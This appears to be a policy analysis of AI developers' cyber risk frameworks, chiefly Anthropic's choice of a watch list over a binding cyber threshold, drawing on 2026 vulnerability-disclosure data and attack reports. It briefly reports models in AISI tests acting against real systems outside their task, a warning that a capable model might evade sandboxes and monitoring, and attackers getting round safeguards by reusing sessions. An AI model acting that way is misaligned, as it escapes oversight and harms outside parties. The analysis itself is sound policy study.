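Anthropic did most of what it had promised, which is the best evidence that the watch list was useful. It worked with outside specialists, tested before release when the policy would have let it wait, and published results more often than every six months. It is harder to judge how much of this the watch-list entry caused. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for hacking before the entry existed, and a company that sells coding models has its own reasons to want to know whether they can hack. But a written commitment probably made it harder to drop the tests when staff were short of time before a launch.

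A watch list also avoids the risk of setting a threshold in the wrong place. If a threshold is too low, the company must either put expensive restrictions on a harmless model or publicly weaken its own rule, and if it is too high, the company can report that a dangerous model falls below it. Anthropic had just faced a mild version of the first problem when it withdrew its self-copying threshold after thirteen months because it had come to think the threshold was too cautious. It would have been reasonable to avoid repeating this with cyber operations, where Anthropic was less sure of the danger.

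I think this argument is weaker than it looks. When Anthropic corrected its self-copying threshold, it only had to add an explanatory paragraph to a change log, and until then the provisional threshold had erred on the side of caution. A provisional cyber threshold could have worked the same way. The six classes of task that Anthropic used for Claude 3 were already a rough draft of one, as were the informal levels in the Claude Opus 4 card. By May 2025, the claim that Anthropic could not describe a dangerous level was no longer very convincing. Its remaining doubts were about how much harm would follow and how much the same abilities would help defenders. These are better reasons to hesitate, but they call for choosing the level and the safeguards carefully, and it isn't obvious that they justify having neither.

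Outsiders also had little means of detecting a breach. Anthropic could test before or after release, and it decided which results mattered. It was still within the policy when it ran only some of its cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.1. An outside reviewer was to check about once a year whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviewer could presumably have confirmed that some tests had taken place, but the review did not cover whether the results called for safeguards. The weapons threshold was also hard to check because the list behind it was confidential. For that threshold, though, Anthropic had to argue that a model was safely below the line and publish a summary of its argument, which critics could challenge.

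The last argument for a watch list is that the developer can turn an entry into a threshold once it knows more. Anthropic gave this as the goal of its assessments, and OpenAI made similar room in 2025 by creating Research Categories for risks it was still studying. But Anthropic set no date for a decision and named no result that would force one, so it could go on assessing for as long as it liked. It could easily have promised that within a year it would either adopt a threshold or publish its reasons for not doing so, or it could have attached the same duty to the rule under which Claude Opus 4 moved on to harder tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported its cyber tests separately from the evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

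## The first reason: the same skills serve defenders

When Anthropic put cyber on its watch list in October 2024, it suggested that defenders might one day use the same skills well enough to make stricter safeguards unnecessary. It made the argument more fully in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement of a program that gave about fifty organizations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. The company wrote that the abilities that make such models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws".

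Suppose a model reads the code of an online shop and notices that the login page passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The shop's programmer needs to know this to repair the page, and a thief needs to know it to break in. Even a request for an exploit does not clearly come from a thief, because a programmer may want one to prove that the flaw is real. A filter that checks only the request will therefore have trouble distinguishing the two. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

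Many people also have an honest use for these skills. Rohlf (2025) complained in *The definition of cyber "defense"* that discussions of AI governance count only the staff who watch for intrusions and respond to them, and leave out the engineers who design software and catch its flaws before release. If he is right, restrictions on security work also affect much ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) supports this. By October 2026, the company's generally available models blocked most cyber work, and it was still trying to reduce false alarms in secure coding. The last step in the argument is that blocked attackers can switch to another model, so blocks mostly hurt people who obey the rules.

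This applies less well to biological weapons. A programmer who finds a flaw can often fix it by changing a few lines, then send the fix to every user at almost no cost. A biologist who identifies a dangerous pathogen still has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a related example, in which even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Defenders of computer networks also routinely need attack skills, since companies hire people to test their systems by breaking into them, while health departments do not release pathogens to test a city's defenses. Dual use is therefore a reason to treat cyber differently from biological weapons, provided that finding flaws leads to fixing them and that attackers have good substitutes.

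### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Imagine that a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a week. Maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software, fix 100 a month, and users take another two months to install each fix. Attackers get an equally good model some time later and find the same flaws. The damage they can do depends heavily on how long the defenders had the model to themselves:

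| Defenders' head start | Flaws fixed | Fixes installed | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| 6 months | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Three months of exclusive access removes only a tenth of the danger. Faster repair helps a great deal. If maintainers fix 200 flaws a month, a six-month head start leaves 200 usable flaws instead of 600. At the old pace, reaching 200 would have taken ten months. A published fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers who compare the old and new code, so the two months before users install it are risky even if attackers have no comparable model.

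The example overstates the risk by assuming that attackers would find every flaw that defenders had found. But it also stops at 1,000, which understates the risk if the model keeps finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, because the backlog would then grow for as long as the search continued.

Project Glasswing's results for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and which volunteers often maintain, look rather like this. In Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), from May, the company wrote that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, recorded the company's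 figures from that week, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, gives those from November:

| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |

The share of flaws patched doubled, which is encouraging. But over those five months, maintainers produced roughly 100 patches a month while Anthropic sent them roughly 650 new reports a month, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. These figures also don't measure how many users installed the patches, and some will not have done so.

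The security company VulnCheck reached a harsher verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since early September, while the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000. Cornelißen objects that the 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, and that Anthropic separately counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 figure is the better measure of repair. The 37,966 findings are also not all confirmed flaws, since outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its tone.

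By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had marked 2 findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 by November. VulnCheck takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while reports wait. Some of those repairs benefit users. But if other researchers can independently find the same flaws within months, attackers presumably can too, which makes a long queue of reports more dangerous.

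Wrong reports also take up maintainers' time. According to Cornelißen, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and was left with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl made public, VulnCheck counts 19 that the project decided were not vulnerabilities, six that it confirmed as low severity and nine still awaiting assessment. Since October, Anthropic has let projects ask for findings that no human has reviewed. These projects get reports sooner but must do more of the checking themselves. Letting a model write the patches too would save more time, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that such patches can introduce new risks.

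The open-source figures cover only the part of the program that outsiders can see. The Hacker News reported that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were critical or high in severity. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because it had survey answers from only some partners. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without telling anyone, as Cornelißen points out, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws the partners fixed. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it on the details.

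Repair goes much better when whoever finds the flaw also controls the system or checks each report carefully. In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post, Greg Brockman wrote that he asked one of OpenAI's models to examine his personal website. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Brockman co-founded OpenAI and the site was simple, so this is more an illustration than a test. Cornelißen's own small project, which verifies every finding before reporting it, has sent 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. A large company with its own engineers can probably get closer to these results than a volunteer who receives fifty reports from strangers.

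Anthropic has largely accepted that finding flaws is easier than getting them fixed. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the company would steadily shift its support toward disclosing flaws, fixing them and getting the repaired software to users. On October 8, when it launched a longer-term effort called the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) wrote that partners had found many flaws, "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also described critical infrastructure as hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix. So by late 2026 defenders had gained something, but not enough to replace the safeguards that their gains were supposed to make unnecessary.

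### Whether attackers can use other models

Few people in the industry expect any developer to keep a lead in hacking ability for long. Brockman wrote that several companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber abilities "only a few months behind the frontier". *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported that, according to most assessments, China already had such abilities or would have them in slightly less than a year. Anthropic made a similar forecast when it launched Glasswing.

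Some go further and doubt that attackers need the best models. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* that "even capable mid-tier systems" could give attackers a meaningful advantage. Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

These claims do not all support the same policy. If attackers already have equally good models, withholding a model achieves little and mainly slows down defenders. If attackers are a few months behind, withholding it gives defenders those months, which in the example above would leave somewhat fewer than 1,000 flaws usable. Baker's point is true but has little bearing on uplift, since a weaker model can do real harm while a stronger one does much more.

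The estimates of the gap are also rough. Brockman's figure is an executive's judgment, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in broad access to its security tools. On this evidence, the gap in 2026 was probably some months, long enough to matter but too short to finish the repairs.

Using substitutes to explain the watch list has a more basic problem. Open-weight models trail in other areas besides hacking. If a rival's model makes safeguards against hacking pointless, it should also make safeguards against biological weapons pointless, yet Anthropic set a weapons threshold. It could have adopted a cyber threshold too and, if attackers caught up, used the exception for unprotected rival models already in its 2024 policy.

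### The defender's window and the longer run

OpenAI calls the time before attackers catch up the "defender's window". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, defines this as a brief period in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to automating the work of finding and fixing flaws, gives two reasons for the advantage: defenders can let a model read their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers are limited to widely available ones. A chart in the guide shows the window as the gap between the defenses in use and the abilities that have spread widely, but OpenAI notes that the curves are illustrative, not measurements or forecasts.

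The second of these advantages exists only if developers keep their best models away from attackers. The argument from the defender's window therefore depends on some form of restriction, at least for a few months. OpenAI does not dispute this, since it had been releasing its strongest cyber abilities only to trusted defenders. But this need for restriction makes the window a poor argument for leaving a dangerous model without required safeguards.

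Whether defenders will keep an advantage after the window closes depends on the offense-defense balance, roughly the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of preventing it. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (Dafoe later helped present Google DeepMind's first framework) asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In their model of software flaws, increases in investment favored attackers when investment was low and defenders once it was high enough.

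A small, similar calculation shows how that can happen. In it, a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the chance that the attacker gets in is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰. When p is 1 percent, the attacker succeeds about 9 percent of the time, because it rarely finds anything. At 50 percent, it succeeds 94 percent of the time. At 99 percent, its chance falls back to about 9 percent, because the defender has fixed almost every flaw.

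In this picture, a moderately good flaw-finding model makes the world more dangerous and an excellent one makes it safer, even though both sides have the same model. This is the most attractive version of the dual-use argument, but it assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If the defender repairs nine in ten, the attacker's chance of getting in at the highest level of skill rises from 9 percent to 68 percent. Open-source maintainers had reached a repair rate of 12 percent by November 2026, and at that rate the attacker would almost certainly get in. Better search helps defenders in the long run only if repair keeps pace, and Glasswing has struggled with repair.

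Brockman's case for optimism relies less on repairing flaws than on preventing them. He expects models to write code with far fewer flaws and to prove mathematically that programs behave as they should, which has been too laborious for people to do on a large scale. This would leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, but new software would benefit first, and hospitals and water utilities may keep running older software for many years.

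In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubted that asking which side the balance favors is very useful. He thought it better to ask how AI will shift the balance, since the goal is to move it toward defense wherever it now stands. According to the summary of his conclusions in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), he expected AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, and possibly to speed up the discovery of flaws, but thought it might also help them design less vulnerable systems. That paper concentrates on trailing-edge organizations, whose security lags behind and for whom the average balance may be little comfort.

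Other recent work also identifies slow adoption as a problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) leans toward the view that attackers have the advantage, because many organizations struggle with even basic security and an attacker needs only one weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, and treats the outcome as depending partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. It notes, for example, that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers can accept tools that often fail. The report could not determine how far AI had changed the frequency of attacks. This research supports helping defenders but gives developers little reason to assume that the help will arrive in time.

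### Trusted access and what it leaves of the argument

The most direct reply to the dual-use argument is that a developer can give a model to defenders without giving it to everyone. Rather than ban a capability, a binding threshold can require the developer to block dangerous requests from the general public, give vetted defenders a less restricted version and protect the model's weights from theft. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2023 policies both allowed for this. In December 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a trusted access program in the same post in which it began preparing as though each new model might reach High, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos in much this way without adopting a cyber threshold.

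Trusted access has drawbacks, and they fall partly on the defenders who most need help. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supports the approach, under the name "differential access", as a way to give defenders time. But its paper *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* warns that many defenders, particularly in critical infrastructure, lack the money, expertise, incentives or trust in current systems to use AI for defense. Open-source code makes up an estimated 70 to 90 percent of modern software, OpenAI notes, and small teams maintain many of the critical projects. Unlike a bank, which can assign someone to apply for access and run the model, a volunteer who maintains a compression library in the evenings may never hear of the program. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likened restricted access to a quarantine that gives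 defenders a head start, and warned that the head start is worthless if they waste it.

These burdens on defenders are the valid part of the dual-use argument. They are larger for cyber than for weapons, because many more people have an honest reason to ask about software flaws. They justify a higher threshold, filters that spare routine coding, and access that small projects can get. They may also justify relaxing the restrictions once an equally capable model is free to download, since a block would then hinder defenders more than attackers. But none of these measures requires going without a cyber threshold, because all of them can be part of its design.

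In 2024 the argument was a more persuasive reason to wait, because models were still too weak to help either side much and nobody knew how quickly defenders would adopt them. By June 2026 Anthropic was writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the program had taught it how to respond "when models cross important capability thresholds", but its policy still contained no such threshold for cyber.

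## The second reason: cyber harm was thought limited and recoverable

Even if models help attackers more than defenders, a developer can argue that the damage would not be bad enough to need a binding threshold, because the frameworks are meant for catastrophes. Past cyberattacks cost a great deal of money and disrupted many organizations, but they killed few people, defenders contained them, and the victims could wipe their machines and start again. Deaths from a pandemic, by contrast, cannot be reversed. Anthropic came close to this argument in February 2025, when it wrote that it was unsure whether the risk from helping hackers was large enough to count as catastrophic.

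The WannaCry attack shows why the argument that cyber harm is limited and recoverable is persuasive. In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom, reached computers in about 150 countries. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that English hospitals canceled more than 19,000 appointments. But *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths at the affected hospitals, although it warned that deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

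NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The recovery depended partly on luck. According to Andy Greenberg's Wired article *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the only surviving copy of some vital network records was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

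The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman gave another reason to expect limited harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, his review of the April 2025 version, he wrote that small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before any large-scale misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can then withdraw it. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* similarly argues that a company hosting a model could plausibly limit catastrophic misuse, including cybercrime, even if users can trick the model into breaking its rules.

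Stein-Perlman's point covered biological and chemical misuse as well as cyber, so it doesn't explain why a company would set thresholds for some of these and not others. But it fits cyber better because of a distinction he drew between abilities that are unacceptable if even one team misuses them and abilities that become a serious problem only when, say, a hundred teams do. Most cybercrime is closer to the hundred-team case, where a company watching its users can catch a few of the teams and act before the rest have done much. With a pathogen, the first success might be catastrophic. Stein-Perlman was not defending weak cyber rules, since OpenAI's cyber threshold worried him more than its others.

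### What counts as a catastrophe

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on other safety measures for lesser harms. Anthropic used nearly the same numbers in its first policy, in 2023.

By July 2026 Anthropic had dropped the numbers from its definition of catastrophic risk. A footnote in its policy ties the term to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy gives a more concrete comparison, an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would have met the 2023 definition, but whether it would meet the current one is unclear. The footnote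 came too late to explain the October 2024 decision, but it makes a cyber threshold harder to justify under the present policy.

A high bar does not necessarily rule out a cyber threshold, however, because OpenAI had such a bar and kept its cyber threshold. Since 2025, it has set thresholds for a danger only if the danger passes five tests. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the ability must be measurable, and there must be a threat model in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with older tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

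The last test comes close to the argument about recovery, but a danger also passes it if victims feel the harm immediately, even when they can later repair the damage. Under the test for new harm, an old kind of attack counts as new if older tools could not produce it on the same scale or at the same cost. OpenAI could therefore include cyber even though the main risk it describes at the High level is a larger volume of existing attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic started with almost the same definition of catastrophe but came to opposite conclusions about cyber, so the definition alone cannot explain Anthropic's choice.

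### One disaster or many small attacks

Greenberg calls NotPetya the most devastating cyberattack in history and reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. He also reports estimates of $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry. OpenAI's threshold is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, and the lowest natural reading of that phrase is $200 billion. By these estimates, NotPetya reached about 5 percent of the threshold and WannaCry 2 to 4 percent.

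History supports leaving cyber out if the bar applies to single events, but the damage from many smaller attacks can add up. For example, one model might give attackers a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, so its expected damage is $5 billion a year. Another might make ordinary break-ins cheaper, leading criminals to carry out 100,000 more of them each year, with average damage of $500,000. Those break-ins would cause $50 billion in damage a year, ten times the expected damage of the first model, and would reach $200 billion after four years. A company that asks only whether one attack could reach the $200 billion bar would restrict the first model and release the second, because each break-in does 0.00025 percent of the required damage.

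A per-event threshold gives no weight to a steady rise in cybercrime, though there are reasons to give it less weight than a single disaster. Insurers can spread the cost of frequent break-ins, and companies can improve their defenses as losses mount, whereas a $500 billion loss in one week might overwhelm insurers and governments combined. It would also be very hard to show that a particular model had caused a general rise in crime.

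Neither OpenAI's definition nor Anthropic's footnote specifies whether the damage must come from a single event, or the period over which to count it. Anthropic has sometimes considered the combined damage from many attacks, as when it included large numbers of ransomware attacks on smaller firms in its September 2025 list of dangers.

### When recovery fails

The claim that cyberattacks kill few people is true so far, but it is weaker than it was in 2017. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance, but even several times as many deaths would be far below the thousands.

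Power and water are a greater worry because so much else depends on them. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. An attack that physically damaged equipment, or hit a grid that nobody could run by hand, might cause an outage lasting weeks. In *Cyber chief*, a press release from November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC reacted on December 1 to news that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a test environment with no planted flaw. That result is evidence of the models' ability, but a long blackout would also require an attacker with a reason to cause one.

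Recovery also depends on how many victims need help at once. Suppose the specialists who rebuild networks can handle 100 large companies at a time and need ten days for each group. If 100 companies are hit on the same day, all are running again in ten days. If 1,000 are hit, the last group is restored on day 100, and the average company is down for 55 days. Ten times as many attacks cause 55 times as much total downtime, even though no attack is more sophisticated. WannaCry and NotPetya are reassuring partly because they happened one at a time.

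A different objection is that hacking can lead to harms outside cyber. Anthropic's 2026 policy treats the theft of a model's weights as one way people could become able to cause a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber ability that can also act alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Such a break-in might cause almost no financial loss. Anthropic's weapons threshold already requires strong protection for its own weights, but that doesn't protect a rival laboratory if someone uses Anthropic's model to break into it. Rebuilding the laboratory's systems wouldn't undo the theft, because the thief would still have a copy of the weights.

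Stein-Perlman limited his point about withdrawal to hosted models, but the NCSC found attackers using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that advanced abilities are moving quickly into models small enough to run cheaply, and that current governance frameworks are not fully equipped to deal with them. Resellers are a problem even for hosted models, because the developer may see only the reseller's account, not the criminal using it.

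Misuse is also harder to notice early when attacks are fast. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the hacker picked the target and asked the model for a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. Loui added that many attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that if one attempt fails, they can open a new session. A threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI could only have affected how much more dangerous the next models were, since people could still have used the older ones.

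### The attacks of autumn 2026

The steady rise in ordinary attacks had been hypothetical until the autumn of 2026. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that lets a model plan and run an intrusion, which security testers had built for their own work. The software was faster and cheaper than people working without it, searched more exhaustively and learned at once from failed attempts. The damage to victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

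The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough for defenders to detect. But attacks on known weaknesses can still be severe. WannaCry did billions of dollars of damage through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, because so many organizations had not installed the patch. The NCSC's findings fit the scenario of many cheap attacks very well, but they don't show how much damage those attacks did, so they don't establish whether the total was approaching any developer's threshold.

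The timing also bears on the idea that people notice misuse while it is small. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 3 officials were warning of a coming surge in attacks, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the rise in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the increase in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September.

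Japan has better numbers. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the incidents of unauthorized access that businesses reported to the country's privacy regulator, which work out roughly as follows:

| Period | Incidents reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
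| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's average. The true number was probably higher, since the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. Some of the increase could also come from companies checking their systems more carefully after hearing about other breaches, or from one widely shared flaw.

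These incidents exposed the records of about 260 million people, a total that is twice Japan's population because it counts some people more than once. Six leaks exposed more than 10 million people each. These figures are an ambiguous measure of severity. A leaked list of names and email addresses may do little harm, and the figures include no deaths or financial losses. But victims recover less from leaks than from other cyber harms, because a company that can rebuild its servers in ten days still cannot make a customer's medical history or home address secret again.

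On December 5 the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that campaigns using AI had been targeting organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. The warning counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure, and the methods it describes center on stealing passwords and data. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. The warning is good evidence that attackers are reaching important organizations, but it reveals little about how much damage they have done or whether it comes close to the disaster that critics of a per-event bar fear.

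Because these attacks move much faster than human hackers, the FBI recommends that organizations set their systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate infected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterward. In 2017, one researcher had time to find WannaCry's off switch by hand. Defenders can still contain a faster attack, but only if they have prepared for it, and the organizations most at risk are often unprepared.

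### Weaknesses in cryptography

On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a different kind of danger from a rise in ordinary break-ins. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had discovered mathematical weaknesses that had always been present in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, but did not name the algorithms or disclose how they found the flaws. They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

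A flaw in a cryptographic method endangers every system that relies on it, rather than just the users of one program, and the remedy is to replace the method everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to the newer standards to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Less well-staffed organizations will presumably take longer. If the weaknesses let an attacker read encrypted data, which the statement leaves open, anyone who has stored intercepted traffic could read it years later, even after the method is replaced.

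This is the best evidence from 2026 that cyber harm could be both very large and hard to reverse, but no attacker is known to have used the weaknesses. Officials also described the danger inconsistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a statement with two other federal bodies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but difficult to exploit. Outsiders cannot estimate how difficult an attack would be without seeing the methods.

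The outcome also depended on who found the weaknesses first. The companies could warn the government, restrict access and begin replacing their own systems before publishing anything, while a criminal group or a hostile state would have done none of that. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, although no cyber threshold in Anthropic's July policy required this.

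## The third reason: dangerous cyber ability was hard to measure

A developer that accepts that a cyberattack could be catastrophic still has to find out whether its model could help someone carry one out. In October 2024 Anthropic complained that the science of evaluation was immature, though it was writing about all its thresholds, not just cyber. By early 2026 other companies were saying much the same about hacking in particular. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), which was based on discussions among the forum's members, called it "inherently difficult" to establish clear cyber thresholds. The difficulty is real, but whether it explains why a developer would put cyber offense on a watch list instead of setting a binding threshold depends on what a threshold requires a test to show.

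### What a test has to show

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing that it has one. In principle, one convincing success is enough to show the ability, but to rule it out, the tester has to argue that a determined attacker with better tools and more patience would fail too. Anthropic's 2024 policy put the burden on this harder task, since the company had to strengthen its safeguards unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. A test under such a rule has to show either that the model is safely below the threshold or that nobody can show this any longer, but it never has to prove that the model is dangerous.

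Safety researchers call the case that a model falls below a danger threshold an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In November 2024, a month after Anthropic's watch list took effect, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published a template for making this argument about hacking, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer identifies ways a model could cause harm, chooses tasks to represent each one, specifies the test conditions and connects the results to the overall claim. For example, to test whether a model could help an amateur shut down a hospital, testers might build a practice network with a hospital's usual weaknesses and see how far the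 model gets. The researchers called the template a proof of concept and left many specifics open, but it set out what evidence a cyber threshold would need.

Failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do something. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in one attempt out of twenty, on average. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60 percent chance of seeing only failures, and may conclude that the model can't break in. If a criminal then uses the same model to make a hundred attempts, the chance of getting in at least once is more than 99 percent.

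### Why scores were hard to interpret

A capture-the-flag puzzle is guaranteed to contain a flaw, but a well-run company has patched its known flaws, spread its data over many machines and hired people to watch for intruders. A model can therefore be good at puzzles and poor at intrusions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was.

A low score can also mislead, because results depend on the tools, time and money that testers give the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made headway against networks once Anthropic gave it an expert's attack tools. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the limit on the computing power a model may use in a test changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A developer that sets a low limit to save money may therefore underestimate what its model can do.

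Testers can't legally measure a model's ability by having it break into real organizations' networks without permission. They can attack products that they own, as the security firm Irregular does in a suite built on real software and hardware, but they can't buy a working bank, with its staff and neglected servers. Making a simulation more realistic also brings risks. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that testers gave models internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that in a small number of runs the models took action against real systems and people outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of the work in October 2026.

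Uplift is even harder to measure, because a trial needs many participants. If a model raised the share of amateurs who could complete a certain intrusion from 20 percent with ordinary tools to 40 percent, the effect would be large, but a trial would need about 160 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. If each participant worked for a week, the trial would take about three years of labor in total, and the company might have replaced the model before the results were ready. Few developers have attempted an uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum lists 44 public documents with cyber evaluations, and only two of them, both from Meta, include one.

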